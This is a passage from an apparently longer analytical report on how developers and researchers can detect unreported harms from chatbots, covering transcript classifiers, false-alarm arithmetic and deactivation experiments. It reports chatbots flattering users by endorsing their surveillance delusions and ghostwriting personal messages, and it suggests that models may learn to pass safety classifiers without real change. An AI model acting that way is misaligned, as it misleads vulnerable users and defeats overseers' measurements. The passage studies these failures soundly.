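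| Suspected mechanism | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| People never learn a new skill | The same day, without AI | When the next course or project requires it |
| An existing skill fades without practice | After three months | Every year, and a month after stopping |
| Weak early training limits a career | At the end of training | After several years in the job |

A study should also continue for a while after people stop using the product, because some differences in one abstention trial appeared only two weeks after it ended.

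Researchers can look for an early marker instead of waiting for the harm itself. Herbst found that many of the patients also had vaginal adenosis, glandular tissue where it doesn't normally grow. He argued for screening exposed girls after puberty, partly because some of the cancers caused no symptoms. In colonoscopy, one experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. Tracking eye movements might therefore reveal a change in how doctors search before their detection rate falls.

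A marker is useful only if it predicts the harm, and to confirm that it does, researchers have to follow the same people until some of them come to harm. In Poland the adenoma detection rate fell by about a fifth, but the average number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before AI to 0.063 after. The endoscopists may have missed mainly growths that would never have hurt anyone, or the study may have been too small to show a drop in how many advanced adenomas they found.

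## Reading conversations and usage patterns for signs of harm

Chatbot developers can find many possible early signs of harm in what users type, such as statements that they have stopped seeing friends, that they can't decide anything without the chatbot, or that strangers are following them. A *proxy signal* is something visible in usage data, such as statements of reliance or night-time use, that investigators take to indicate a harm they can't see directly. Software can search millions of conversations for these signals, including conversations with people who would never complain, but showing that a signal is associated with a harm takes more work than finding the signal.

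### Turning a suspicion into a measure

Suppose investigators suspect that a chatbot is crowding out its users' friends. They could proceed like this:

1. Define a sign that a reader can find in a transcript. "The user is isolated" is too vague, but "the user says there is nobody else they can talk to about a personal problem" will do.
2. Write a rubric with several grades and examples of each. Someone who jokes that the chatbot is their best friend might rate as "none", and someone who cancels plans to keep talking to it as "severe".
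3. Have a language model grade the conversations by the rubric.
4. Have people grade a sample without seeing the model's grades, and compare the two.
5. Check the grades against something outside the chat, such as how many friends the same users say they met last month.

In step 4, people need to read unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones. For example, if the model flags 10,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers read 500 of these and agree with 200, about 4,000 of the flags are correct. If the reviewers also read 500 unflagged conversations and none contain the sign, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 0.6% of the other 990,000, or about 5,900, could still contain it. The model may have caught anywhere from 40% to all of the cases.

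Step 5 is necessary because the model and the reviewers read the same text and can misread it in the same way. For example, they can agree that a user sounds like she has no friends when she has only had a bad evening.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues took the first four steps with conversations from Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Losing a skill doesn't in itself count as disempowerment,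 so the method would mostly miss the student who can no longer write an essay.

Transcripts seldom show what people value or what they do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly graded conversations on their *potential* to lead to disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor, who controls both a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Any doctor could therefore disempower patients, but a good one doesn't. They counted disempowerment as *actualized* only if the conversation contained some evidence of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

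The rubric has four grades, from none to severe, for each of the three kinds of distortion (beliefs, value judgments and actions). In an example of "none" for beliefs, a user fears that his headaches mean a brain tumour, and the chatbot says that other causes are more common and recommends a doctor. In a "severe" example, a user wants to invest his life savings because he believes he can predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon, and the chatbot praises his accuracy. The researchers graded four "amplifying factors" in the same way: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

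The researchers applied the rubric to 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these and wrote a short description of what happened in each. Software then clustered similar descriptions, and a model summarized each cluster, so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

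Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the figure was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations. A developer who tracks only the overall rate could therefore see it fall just because more programmers signed up.

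In these clusters, users' beliefs became distorted mostly because Claude agreed with what they already suspected, and seldom because it made something up. Users often reported ordinary events as proof of surveillance, Claude agreed in capital letters, and the theory grew. In the cases about actions, Claude wrote whole messages for users to send to romantic interests, and sometimes told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and rarely objected to what they got.

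Signs of actualized distortion were rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, with none for value judgments. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That holds only if the classifier raises few false alarms, because wrongly flagging about one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%. The researchers tested it on a handful of genuine cases and argue that an error-prone classifier would have flagged many spurious ones during their search.

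The test of the main classifiers was also fairly small. One person graded 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 grades. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and came within one grade on 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one grade of everything except "severe". The researchers had to include many serious cases, so the test can't show how often the classifier raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

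### How users rated the flagged conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, so Sharma and colleagues could also grade about 560,000 of them, from October 2024 to November 2025. The *positivity rate*, the share of rated conversations with a thumbs up rather than a thumbs down, was 79.8% overall. For each of the three kinds of distortion, the rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential. The pattern was similar across topics, so it isn't just because people who ask about relationships give more positive ratings than programmers.

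In actualized cases, users who appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgment, or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, gave ratings well below the baseline. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave ratings above it, and most of them showed no regret. A developer searching thumbs-down ratings for harm would find some of the people who regretted a message to an ex-partner, but very few of those who had become convinced that their relatives were conspiring against them.

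The method itself creates part of the split. The classifier detects adopted beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to click thumbs up. It detects distorted actions largely from expressions of regret, which are likely to come with a thumbs down. The figure for value judgments is the least reliable because the researchers never found a confirmed case to test that classifier on. Ratings are still a poor way to find false beliefs, but the size of the gap between the groups means little.

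The study has other limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues point out. They saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who left convinced of a plot changed his mind the next day. Users who rate their conversations may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more candid answer, though the experiments on flattery by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues suggest that many would have liked it less. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, but that could be because users rated a different mix of conversations. For example, if a better model makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers click thumbs down, and personal conversations make up more of the rated ones.

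The researchers also checked whether a preference model would reproduce the users' preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated 32 answers to each, and had a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers pick the best. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

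In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, could follow the same users across conversations. They ran 25 classifiers on over 3 million spoken conversations, with no human reading them. One classifier detected whether the user was seeking support, and another whether the assistant had used a pet name such as "honey".

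Researchers compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and the one for pet names more than twice as often. But among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, the typical user triggered most classifiers in less than 1% of conversations, while a few did so in more than half.

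This study did attempt step 5. About 400 of the users had also answered a survey, and those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is evidence that the classifiers pick up something real, but it doesn't show harm, because people who call a chatbot a friend can also have plenty of human friends. The survey also missed many of the people the study was about, because it appeared as a pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

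Usage logs alone can mislead developers about what causes emotional conversations. In one study, spoken conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones. But in a parallel four-week trial, researchers assigned people to voice or text and found no clear sign that voice draws people into emotional conversations. People who want such conversations probably choose to speak. A developer who had only the logs might have removed the voice feature without making conversations any less emotional.

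Long conversations are also more likely to be falsely flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and a conversation counts as flagged when any of its messages is, then it will flag 2% of 20-message conversations by mistake and 39% of 500-message ones. Heavy users would look troubled even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues warn of this bias and adjust for it in an appendix.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

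In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who show signs of serious trouble. The last column applies each share to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
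| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up.

These are estimates of how many people are in trouble. ChatGPT may have harmed some of them, helped others and made no difference to the rest. OpenAI also warned that the numbers could change substantially as its methods improve.

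According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a press report from October 2026, OpenAI says that its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. These figures measure the models' behaviour in a test, not how many users show signs of harm. If the 2025 percentages still held, the more than 900 million weekly users would include about 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, but there is no particular reason to think the percentages have stayed the same.

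### When most flagged users are false alarms

Even a good classifier is usually wrong when it flags something rare. Suppose a chatbot harms 1 user in 1,000. A classifier catches 90% of harmed users (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes over 99% of the others (its *specificity*). Out of 100,000 users:

| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
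| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged users, or about 8%, have been harmed. The share of users flagged, 1.1%, is eleven times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. But it doesn't publish error rates for its detection system or say whether it subtracted false alarms from its estimates. A system that wrongly flagged 7 users in 10,000 would produce the whole 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania even if nobody had either.

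Investigators who know the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) gives 0.001, the correct answer. But if researchers believe the false-alarm rate is 1.1% when it is 1%, the result is slightly below zero and they miss the harm. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, they would need people to label about 38,000 unharmed users.

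Comparing two versions of a chatbot is easier, because false alarms largely cancel out. If the flagged share rises from 1.09% to 1.18%, the number of harmed users has roughly doubled, provided that the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Those rates may have changed, because a new version that writes more warmly could set off the classifier more often without affecting users any differently.

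Flags are also more reliable in a group where the harm is common. If 5% of a group had been harmed, the same classifier would be correct for 83% of the people it flags. This is another reason to study the heaviest users, as Phang and colleagues recommend. A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models reading the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, so a short questionnaire or a conversation with a clinician is a better second check than another model.

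Whether 8% is good enough depends on the response. Offering 1,089 people a helpline link to reach 90 would do very little harm. Suspending their accounts or calling the police would greatly harm the other 999.

### What people say they use a companion for

Transcripts can also correct what people say about themselves. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang and colleagues at Stanford studied users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Few users named companionship as their main purpose, but it was far more common in the transcripts. A developer who relied on a survey of purposes would have concluded that people used the service mostly for entertainment.

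The survey asked for one "primary use" and offered choices such as productivity, entertainment and social use. Someone who opens the app for fun and ends up telling a character about her divorce could truthfully answer "entertainment". So some of the gap comes from making people choose only one purpose, and users weren't necessarily hiding anything or fooling themselves. A better question would let them tick several purposes, or ask what they talked about last time.

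The transcripts came from volunteers. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 244 of the 1,131 people surveyed donated their chats, totaling 4,363 sessions and over 400,000 messages. The transcripts may still understate companionship, because people with the most intimate conversations may have been the least willing to share them. They could also overstate it if the most devoted users were the most eager to take part.

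Zhang and colleagues also found that people with few friends who sought emotional support from the characters had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). This is only a correlation, although the headline suggests a causal effect. The researchers are now studying which features of the conversations might be responsible.

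### Hours, nights and failed attempts to quit

Some signals don't require reading conversations. Phang and colleagues found that total time spent predicted emotional use of ChatGPT better than anything else they looked at. Time is easy to measure and intrudes less on privacy, but it can't distinguish three hours of programming from three hours of talking about a breakup. It is most useful for choosing whom to study more closely. Daily hours also don't show how many months someone has been using the product, which may matter as much.

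Average time spent is nearly useless for detecting harm. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If 98% of teenagers used it for ten minutes a day and 2% for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes, even though some teenagers' use was as heavy as the Raine complaint alleges.

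OpenAI also said that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this doesn't show that the reminders work, because many conversations would have ended in that time anyway. OpenAI could test the reminders by withholding them from a random share of long sessions.

Night-time use can be a sign of lost sleep, but it is also common among nurses on night shifts and parents of newborns, and a phone set to the wrong time zone can make daytime use look like night-time use. Comparing users with their own past behavior filters out some of these cases. A man who has always chatted at 2 a.m. is probably on a late schedule, whereas one who moved from the afternoon to 2 a.m. over six weeks deserves a closer look. Even then, an investigator can't tell from the timing whether the chatbot is keeping him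 awake or he is awake for another reason and wants company.

Failed attempts to quit seem to be better evidence of harm, because they reflect the person's own judgment that they should stop. Someone who deletes an app three times and reinstalls it each time apparently wants to stop and can't. Conversations contain similar evidence. In one cluster of Claude users who had no other emotional outlet, about half called the habit a problem and carried on. But this signal misses everyone who has never tried to stop, including people who are content with a habit even though they are losing friends because of it. It also wrongly flags people who reinstalled an app because they needed it for work.

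Whether any of this amounts to addiction is disputed. A study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, analysed 334 Reddit posts about chatbot addiction. Such posts can show what people who consider themselves addicted experience and suggest signs to look for in logs, but they can't show how common the experience is or whether a clinician would agree that these people are addicted. A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in late 2026 found that the evidence so far does not establish either addiction or true attachment.

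The two are compatible, because people can struggle to stop doing something without being clinically addicted, and the evidence for a diagnosis is weak partly because few studies have looked for one. For an investigator, the label matters less than *emotional dependence*, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional support so much that its absence causes distress or impairs daily life. Logs are poor evidence of this because they don't record what happens when people are without the chatbot.

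### Signals that turn into targets

A signal can work well until a developer tries to lower it. Suppose a chatbot tends to call its most dependent users "honey". The developer can easily ban pet names, but those users will be just as dependent, and counting pet names will no longer help identify them. Similarly, a three-hour limit on sessions would turn one long session into two shorter ones. Users may also start avoiding the word "suicide" once they discover that it brings up a helpline message.

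The same thing can happen without anyone gaming the number. If a team tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it selects partly for less harm and partly for measurement errors that happened to lower the count. If the versions differ as much in measurement error as in real harm, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, on average. Training directly against a classifier is riskier, because it rewards any change that the classifier fails to flag, including subtler manipulation like that seen by Williams and colleagues.

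OpenAI's October 2025 figures may partly reflect this effect. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to train the model and to track its performance. It also asked clinicians to compare replies.

| Topic | Replies failing the automated test, previous and new GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies from GPT-4o to new GPT-5, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% → 8% | 39% |
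| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 42% |

The automated failures fell by 61% to 94%, considerably more than the clinicians' figures. The two comparisons use different older models and different conversations, so the gap proves nothing by itself, but it is what one would expect if the model had partly learned the test. The choice of test cases probably also exaggerated the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of those failures were probably bad luck, and any new model would have done better on them. The clinicians also disagreed with one another at times. Their verdicts on whether a reply was acceptable matched 71% to 77% of the time,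 compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

A developer can keep a measure informative by not using it in training or release decisions, ideally by having another team or an outside group run it. Otherwise, a model can learn to avoid every phrase a classifier looks for without any change in how many friends its users meet in a month. The developer should also repeat step 5 after each major update, since a signal that correlated with loneliness in one version may not in the next.

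## Measuring effects by having people stop using the product

Transcripts can't show how many friends a user would have met without the chatbot, but researchers can estimate this by having people stop using it. In a *deactivation experiment*, they randomly assign some existing users to stop using a product for a set time, and pay them to do so. Both groups answer the same questions about their lives before and after, such as how often they feel left out. If the people who stopped become less lonely than those who carried on, the product was probably contributing to their loneliness, even if nobody in either group suspected it.

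The method also suits products that nearly everyone already has, because it doesn't require people who have never used them.

### How the experiment works

1. Ask each person how much money they would need to stop for, say, two weeks. Enrol those whose price the budget can cover.
2. Measure the outcomes, then assign each person by chance to the full break or to a token break of a day or a week.
3. Enforce the break by suspending accounts or blocking access, and check for cheating.
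4. Measure both groups during the break and at the end.
5. Let everyone return to the product and measure them again some weeks later.

In step 1, people may exaggerate in the hope of a higher payment. Economists often deal with this by drawing the offer at random after the person has named her lowest price. If the offer is at least that high, she receives it and has to stop. Otherwise, she gets nothing and carries on as before. Her best answer is therefore the amount that stopping would actually cost her. Suppose that is $40 in lost convenience. If she claims $60 and the computer draws $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims $20 and it draws $30, she has to stop and ends up $10 worse off.

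Having the comparison group take a short break keeps the groups comparable. Everyone volunteers to quit and does so at least briefly, so dropout rates are less likely to differ between groups, and participants have less reason to guess what the researchers hope to hear.

Some people will cheat. Researchers can't simply drop them, because those who fail to stay away may be the most dependent on the product. They compare the groups as assigned and then, to estimate what stopping does, adjust for how far people complied:

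effect of stopping = difference between the groups as assigned / difference in abstention

If the group told to stop uses the product 80% less than the other group and ends up 0.08 standard deviations less lonely, the estimated effect of stopping completely is a drop in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations. This assumes that being told to stop affects loneliness only by reducing use.

### Facebook and Instagram

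*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and placed a lower dollar value on it.

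*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to stop using the platform for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 for staying off it for six weeks, and the rest, the comparison group, received $25 for staying off it for one week. Meta suspended their accounts during that time. At the end of the six weeks, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, a period that began after the comparison group had returned.

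| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Significance after adjusting for the study's other outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Where the median user would move, in percentiles | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | None detectable |

The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' own threshold of 0.05. The last two rows show that Instagram users moved all their freed time to other apps, and Facebook users moved about three-quarters of theirs. The experiment therefore compares Facebook mostly with YouTube, TikTok and web browsing, and partly with time offline.

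Readers disagreed about whether effects of this size matter. A post on X called the results "shocking", and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, replied that the study found little evidence of harm. The Facebook effect is about 22% of the average gain from psychological interventions such as mindfulness training, and the Instagram effect is about 15%. Averaged over both platforms, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Seven far smaller experiments had earlier found an average effect of 0.11. Reason also noted that eight of the 27 co-authors worked at Meta, although under the terms of the project the academics controlled the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication.

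A small average improvement can still help many people. By the same bell-curve calculation as for loneliness, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations for everyone would cut the share of users in a very bad state from 2.3% to about 2.0%, or 3,000 fewer people per million. The effect can also be larger than average in some groups. For women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and the differences between the age and gender groups could be chance (p = 0.062).

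Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what would justify acting on them. For someone looking for unreported harm, it matters more that detecting the shift took an experiment with thousands of people.

Meta also ran a deactivation study, called Project Mercury, in 2020. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing the company. According to the filing, the study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The school districts accuse Meta of shelving the research and blaming the results on bad press about the company, although some of its staff considered them valid. Meta replied that it had stopped the project because the method was flawed.

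Bad press could have influenced the answers. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and then report feeling better. Researchers can't hide from participants that they have stopped using Facebook. A company that suspects this problem could repeat the study with outcomes that depend less on participants' expectations, such as sleep recorded by a wristband or a friend's report of how often the two of them met.

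### Two weeks without AI assistants

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large experiment of this kind on chatbots. The experiment recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for help with tasks. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

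Between May and July 2026, the researchers assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. They paid participants $40 a week, which came to $80 for the long break and $5.71 for the short one. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI services and checked people's ChatGPT history for messages sent from any device. Participants completed a survey at the start, four more over the two weeks, and a last one two weeks after the break ended. They also filled out short daily questionnaires.

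The table shows the effect of the long break, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| People met, from daily questionnaires | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

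An effect of −0.10 would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. According to the paper's abstract, time spent socializing rose significantly. The average difference between the groups over the two weeks was not significant, but the gap widened from day to day (p < 0.001).

The researchers detected no change in emotional state or general well-being. This doesn't conflict with the Facebook experiment, because this trial had about a thirtieth as many people. Two weeks after the break, for example, the estimate for emotional state was +0.076 (p = 0.294), with a margin of error that easily includes both zero and the Facebook effect.

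Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small exchanges between people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for project ideas. In written answers after the long break, 7.7% of participants described turning to people for something they would have asked an AI, and 18.8% said they had sought more contact in general. Another 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers didn't compare these answers with the other group's, so they illustrate the explanation but don't confirm it. If it is right, hardly anyone would report the harm, because a user who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT has no reason to think about the conversation it replaced.

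The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021), but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day (p = 0.965). Perhaps people take months to form a habit of asking the chatbot first, and that habit then matters more than the time they spend on it. But people who joined early may also differ from later users in other ways. A developer who looks for harm only among the heaviest daily users might miss this effect.

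Two weeks after the break, the long-break group was still less lonely (β = −0.16, p = 0.016). The earlier figure of 0.10 averages several surveys, while this one comes from a single survey that only 442 people answered, so the difference doesn't show that the effect grew. The effect may have lasted because people kept up the contacts they had revived. They also reported using AI less than before.

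### Weak points of the AI trial

Participants were a narrow group. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website for paid research, and required participants to use Chrome and be willing to give up their chatbot for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would need $200 a week, who may be the kind of user investigators worry about most. The Facebook and Instagram experiment had the same problem, since fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed it.

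*Differential attrition*, unequal dropout between the groups, is more serious because it can create or hide an effect. In the long-break group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74.3% in the short-break group, presumably because $80 is a stronger incentive to stay than $5.71. Economists check how much this could matter by discarding the extra finishers from the group with less dropout, choosing those whose removal would change the result most. Here that means discarding the loneliest 13.6% of long-break finishers, then repeating the check with the least lonely 13.6% instead. If loneliness follows a bell curve, these removals shift the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations in opposite directions, more than twice the effect. In the Facebook experiment, the gap in completion was only about two percentage points, so the same check moves the average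 by about 0.05 standard deviations, too little to eliminate the effect of 0.060.

This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that dropout was so lopsided. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout using participants' earlier answers. This works only if those answers explain who left, so it fails if people left because the two weeks were going badly, which the researchers would not have seen.

The trial was also small for an effect of this size, and a first significant result from a small trial is often an overestimate. Zhao and colleagues chose 625 people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than that, but the reported p-value still implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01. An estimate closer to zero than about 0.09 would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, a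 trial like this would reach significance only about one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 75% too large.

The main analysis also departed from the preregistered plan, which was to compare the first survey with the one at the end of the break, adjusting for people's starting scores. Zhao and colleagues instead used a model that combines all the surveys, and added demographic characteristics. They disclose both changes and report that an analysis closer to the original, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates "similar in magnitude and direction". Leaving out the demographic characteristics also made little difference. These checks are reassuring about the size of the effect, but a similar estimate based on less data can still fall short of statistical significance. Zhao and colleagues had also named loneliness and emotional state as separate predictions, so they did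 not correct for testing both. Such a correction would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056.

Finally, nearly all the outcomes are self-reported. In the last survey, the long-break group reported spending much less time with AI than the short-break group (β = −0.43). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records are noisy and cover only ChatGPT, so the self-reports may still be right. But people who have just been paid to give up AI may like to think they have changed, and if they underreport their use, they may also overstate how much less lonely they are.

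Cheating would have had the opposite effect, making the groups more alike. Of the long-break participants who finished, 81.4% complied fully, as far as the researchers could tell. The true figure may be lower, because a browser extension can't block a rival chatbot's app on a phone. OpenAI's mental health grant programme helped pay the participants, but according to the paper, the company had no part in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

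The result is strong enough to justify a larger trial, but not to estimate the total effect across everyone who uses ChatGPT. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,600 people per group, by the rule that each group needs 16/d² people, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Repeated surveys would lower that number. Paying two groups of 1,600 at this trial's rates would cost about $210,000, which any large developer could afford.

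### What removing a product cannot show

Giving up a product is different from never having had it. People who stop drinking coffee often get headaches, but that doesn't mean coffee prevents headaches in people who have never drunk it. A user who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot may be miserable in her first week without it, and a short trial would then make the chatbot look good for her. Someone who stopped calling friends a year ago may need months to rebuild those friendships, so a short trial could miss that benefit of quitting. A trial can also overstate the benefits, because people may enjoy the novelty of a break or feel proud of themselves for taking one. In the AI trial, the long-break group felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the break, but not at the end of it. These effects may take time to appear, or participants may have been pleased that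 they lasted 14 days.

Daily measurements help separate these explanations. Distress from withdrawal should be strongest at first and then fade, whereas a revived social life should build slowly. The widening gap in social contact in the AI trial fits the second pattern, but 14 days is too short to see where the gap levels off. Researchers should also plan for participants who rely on the chatbot in a crisis, because stopping suddenly could be dangerous for them.

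Blocking a whole product doesn't show which part of it caused an effect. The extension blocked 36 services with all their functions, so the loneliness could come from flattery, from memory, or from quick answers to questions that people used to ask one another. If flattery is the cause, the developer can train it away, but making answers bad enough that users go back to asking their relatives would make the product worse. A developer can test single features by switching off memory or voice for randomly chosen users. It could also have the assistant occasionally suggest that the user ask someone she knows.

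Deactivation experiments on individuals may also understate the effect of a whole group stopping, because the participant's friends keep using the product. When one student gives up ChatGPT, her classmates still ask it questions they might have asked her. She would have more company if they all stopped, since she would turn to her classmates and they would also turn to her.

Facebook opened to American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, which let researchers study its effect on entire groups. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Mental health declined by 0.085 standard deviations, as Allcott and colleagues report, roughly 40% more than in the 2020 Facebook experiment. The effect may be larger because whole campuses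 joined together, but it could also be because Facebook had no news feed in 2004 or because everyone in the study was a student. Researchers could run a similar study of chatbots by having schools or offices introduce or suspend them in random order. They would need many schools or offices, because a thousand pupils in two schools count as only two groups.

### Why people want to be paid

Everyone who joined the AI trial had asked to be paid to stop using AI, though stopping seems to have made people less lonely on average. Economists usually treat the payment people demand for giving up a product as a measure of what it is worth to them. By that standard, the participants were better off with AI, and the $80 compensated them for a loss.

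They may have been right. Loneliness is only one outcome, and a chatbot that saves an hour of tedious work each week could be worth $40 to someone who knows that she chats less with colleagues because of it. Working hours did not change during the trial, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much people got done or how unpleasant the work was.

People may also overvalue a product because they don't know what it does to them. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, participants valued Facebook less after four weeks without it, which suggests some had overestimated how much they would miss it. Habit could have a similar effect if people ask for money because stopping takes effort.

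People may want a product only because others have it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, under different conditions. They told students that a mass deactivation would really take place if two-thirds of those at their university signed up.

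| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they want to quit alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment they want to quit when other participating students are asked to quit too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users for whom the product's existence has negative value | 64% | 48% |

The average TikTok user wanted $59 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which each user would be worse off leaving alone. Users described a fear of missing out. The version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 reaches the same conclusion.

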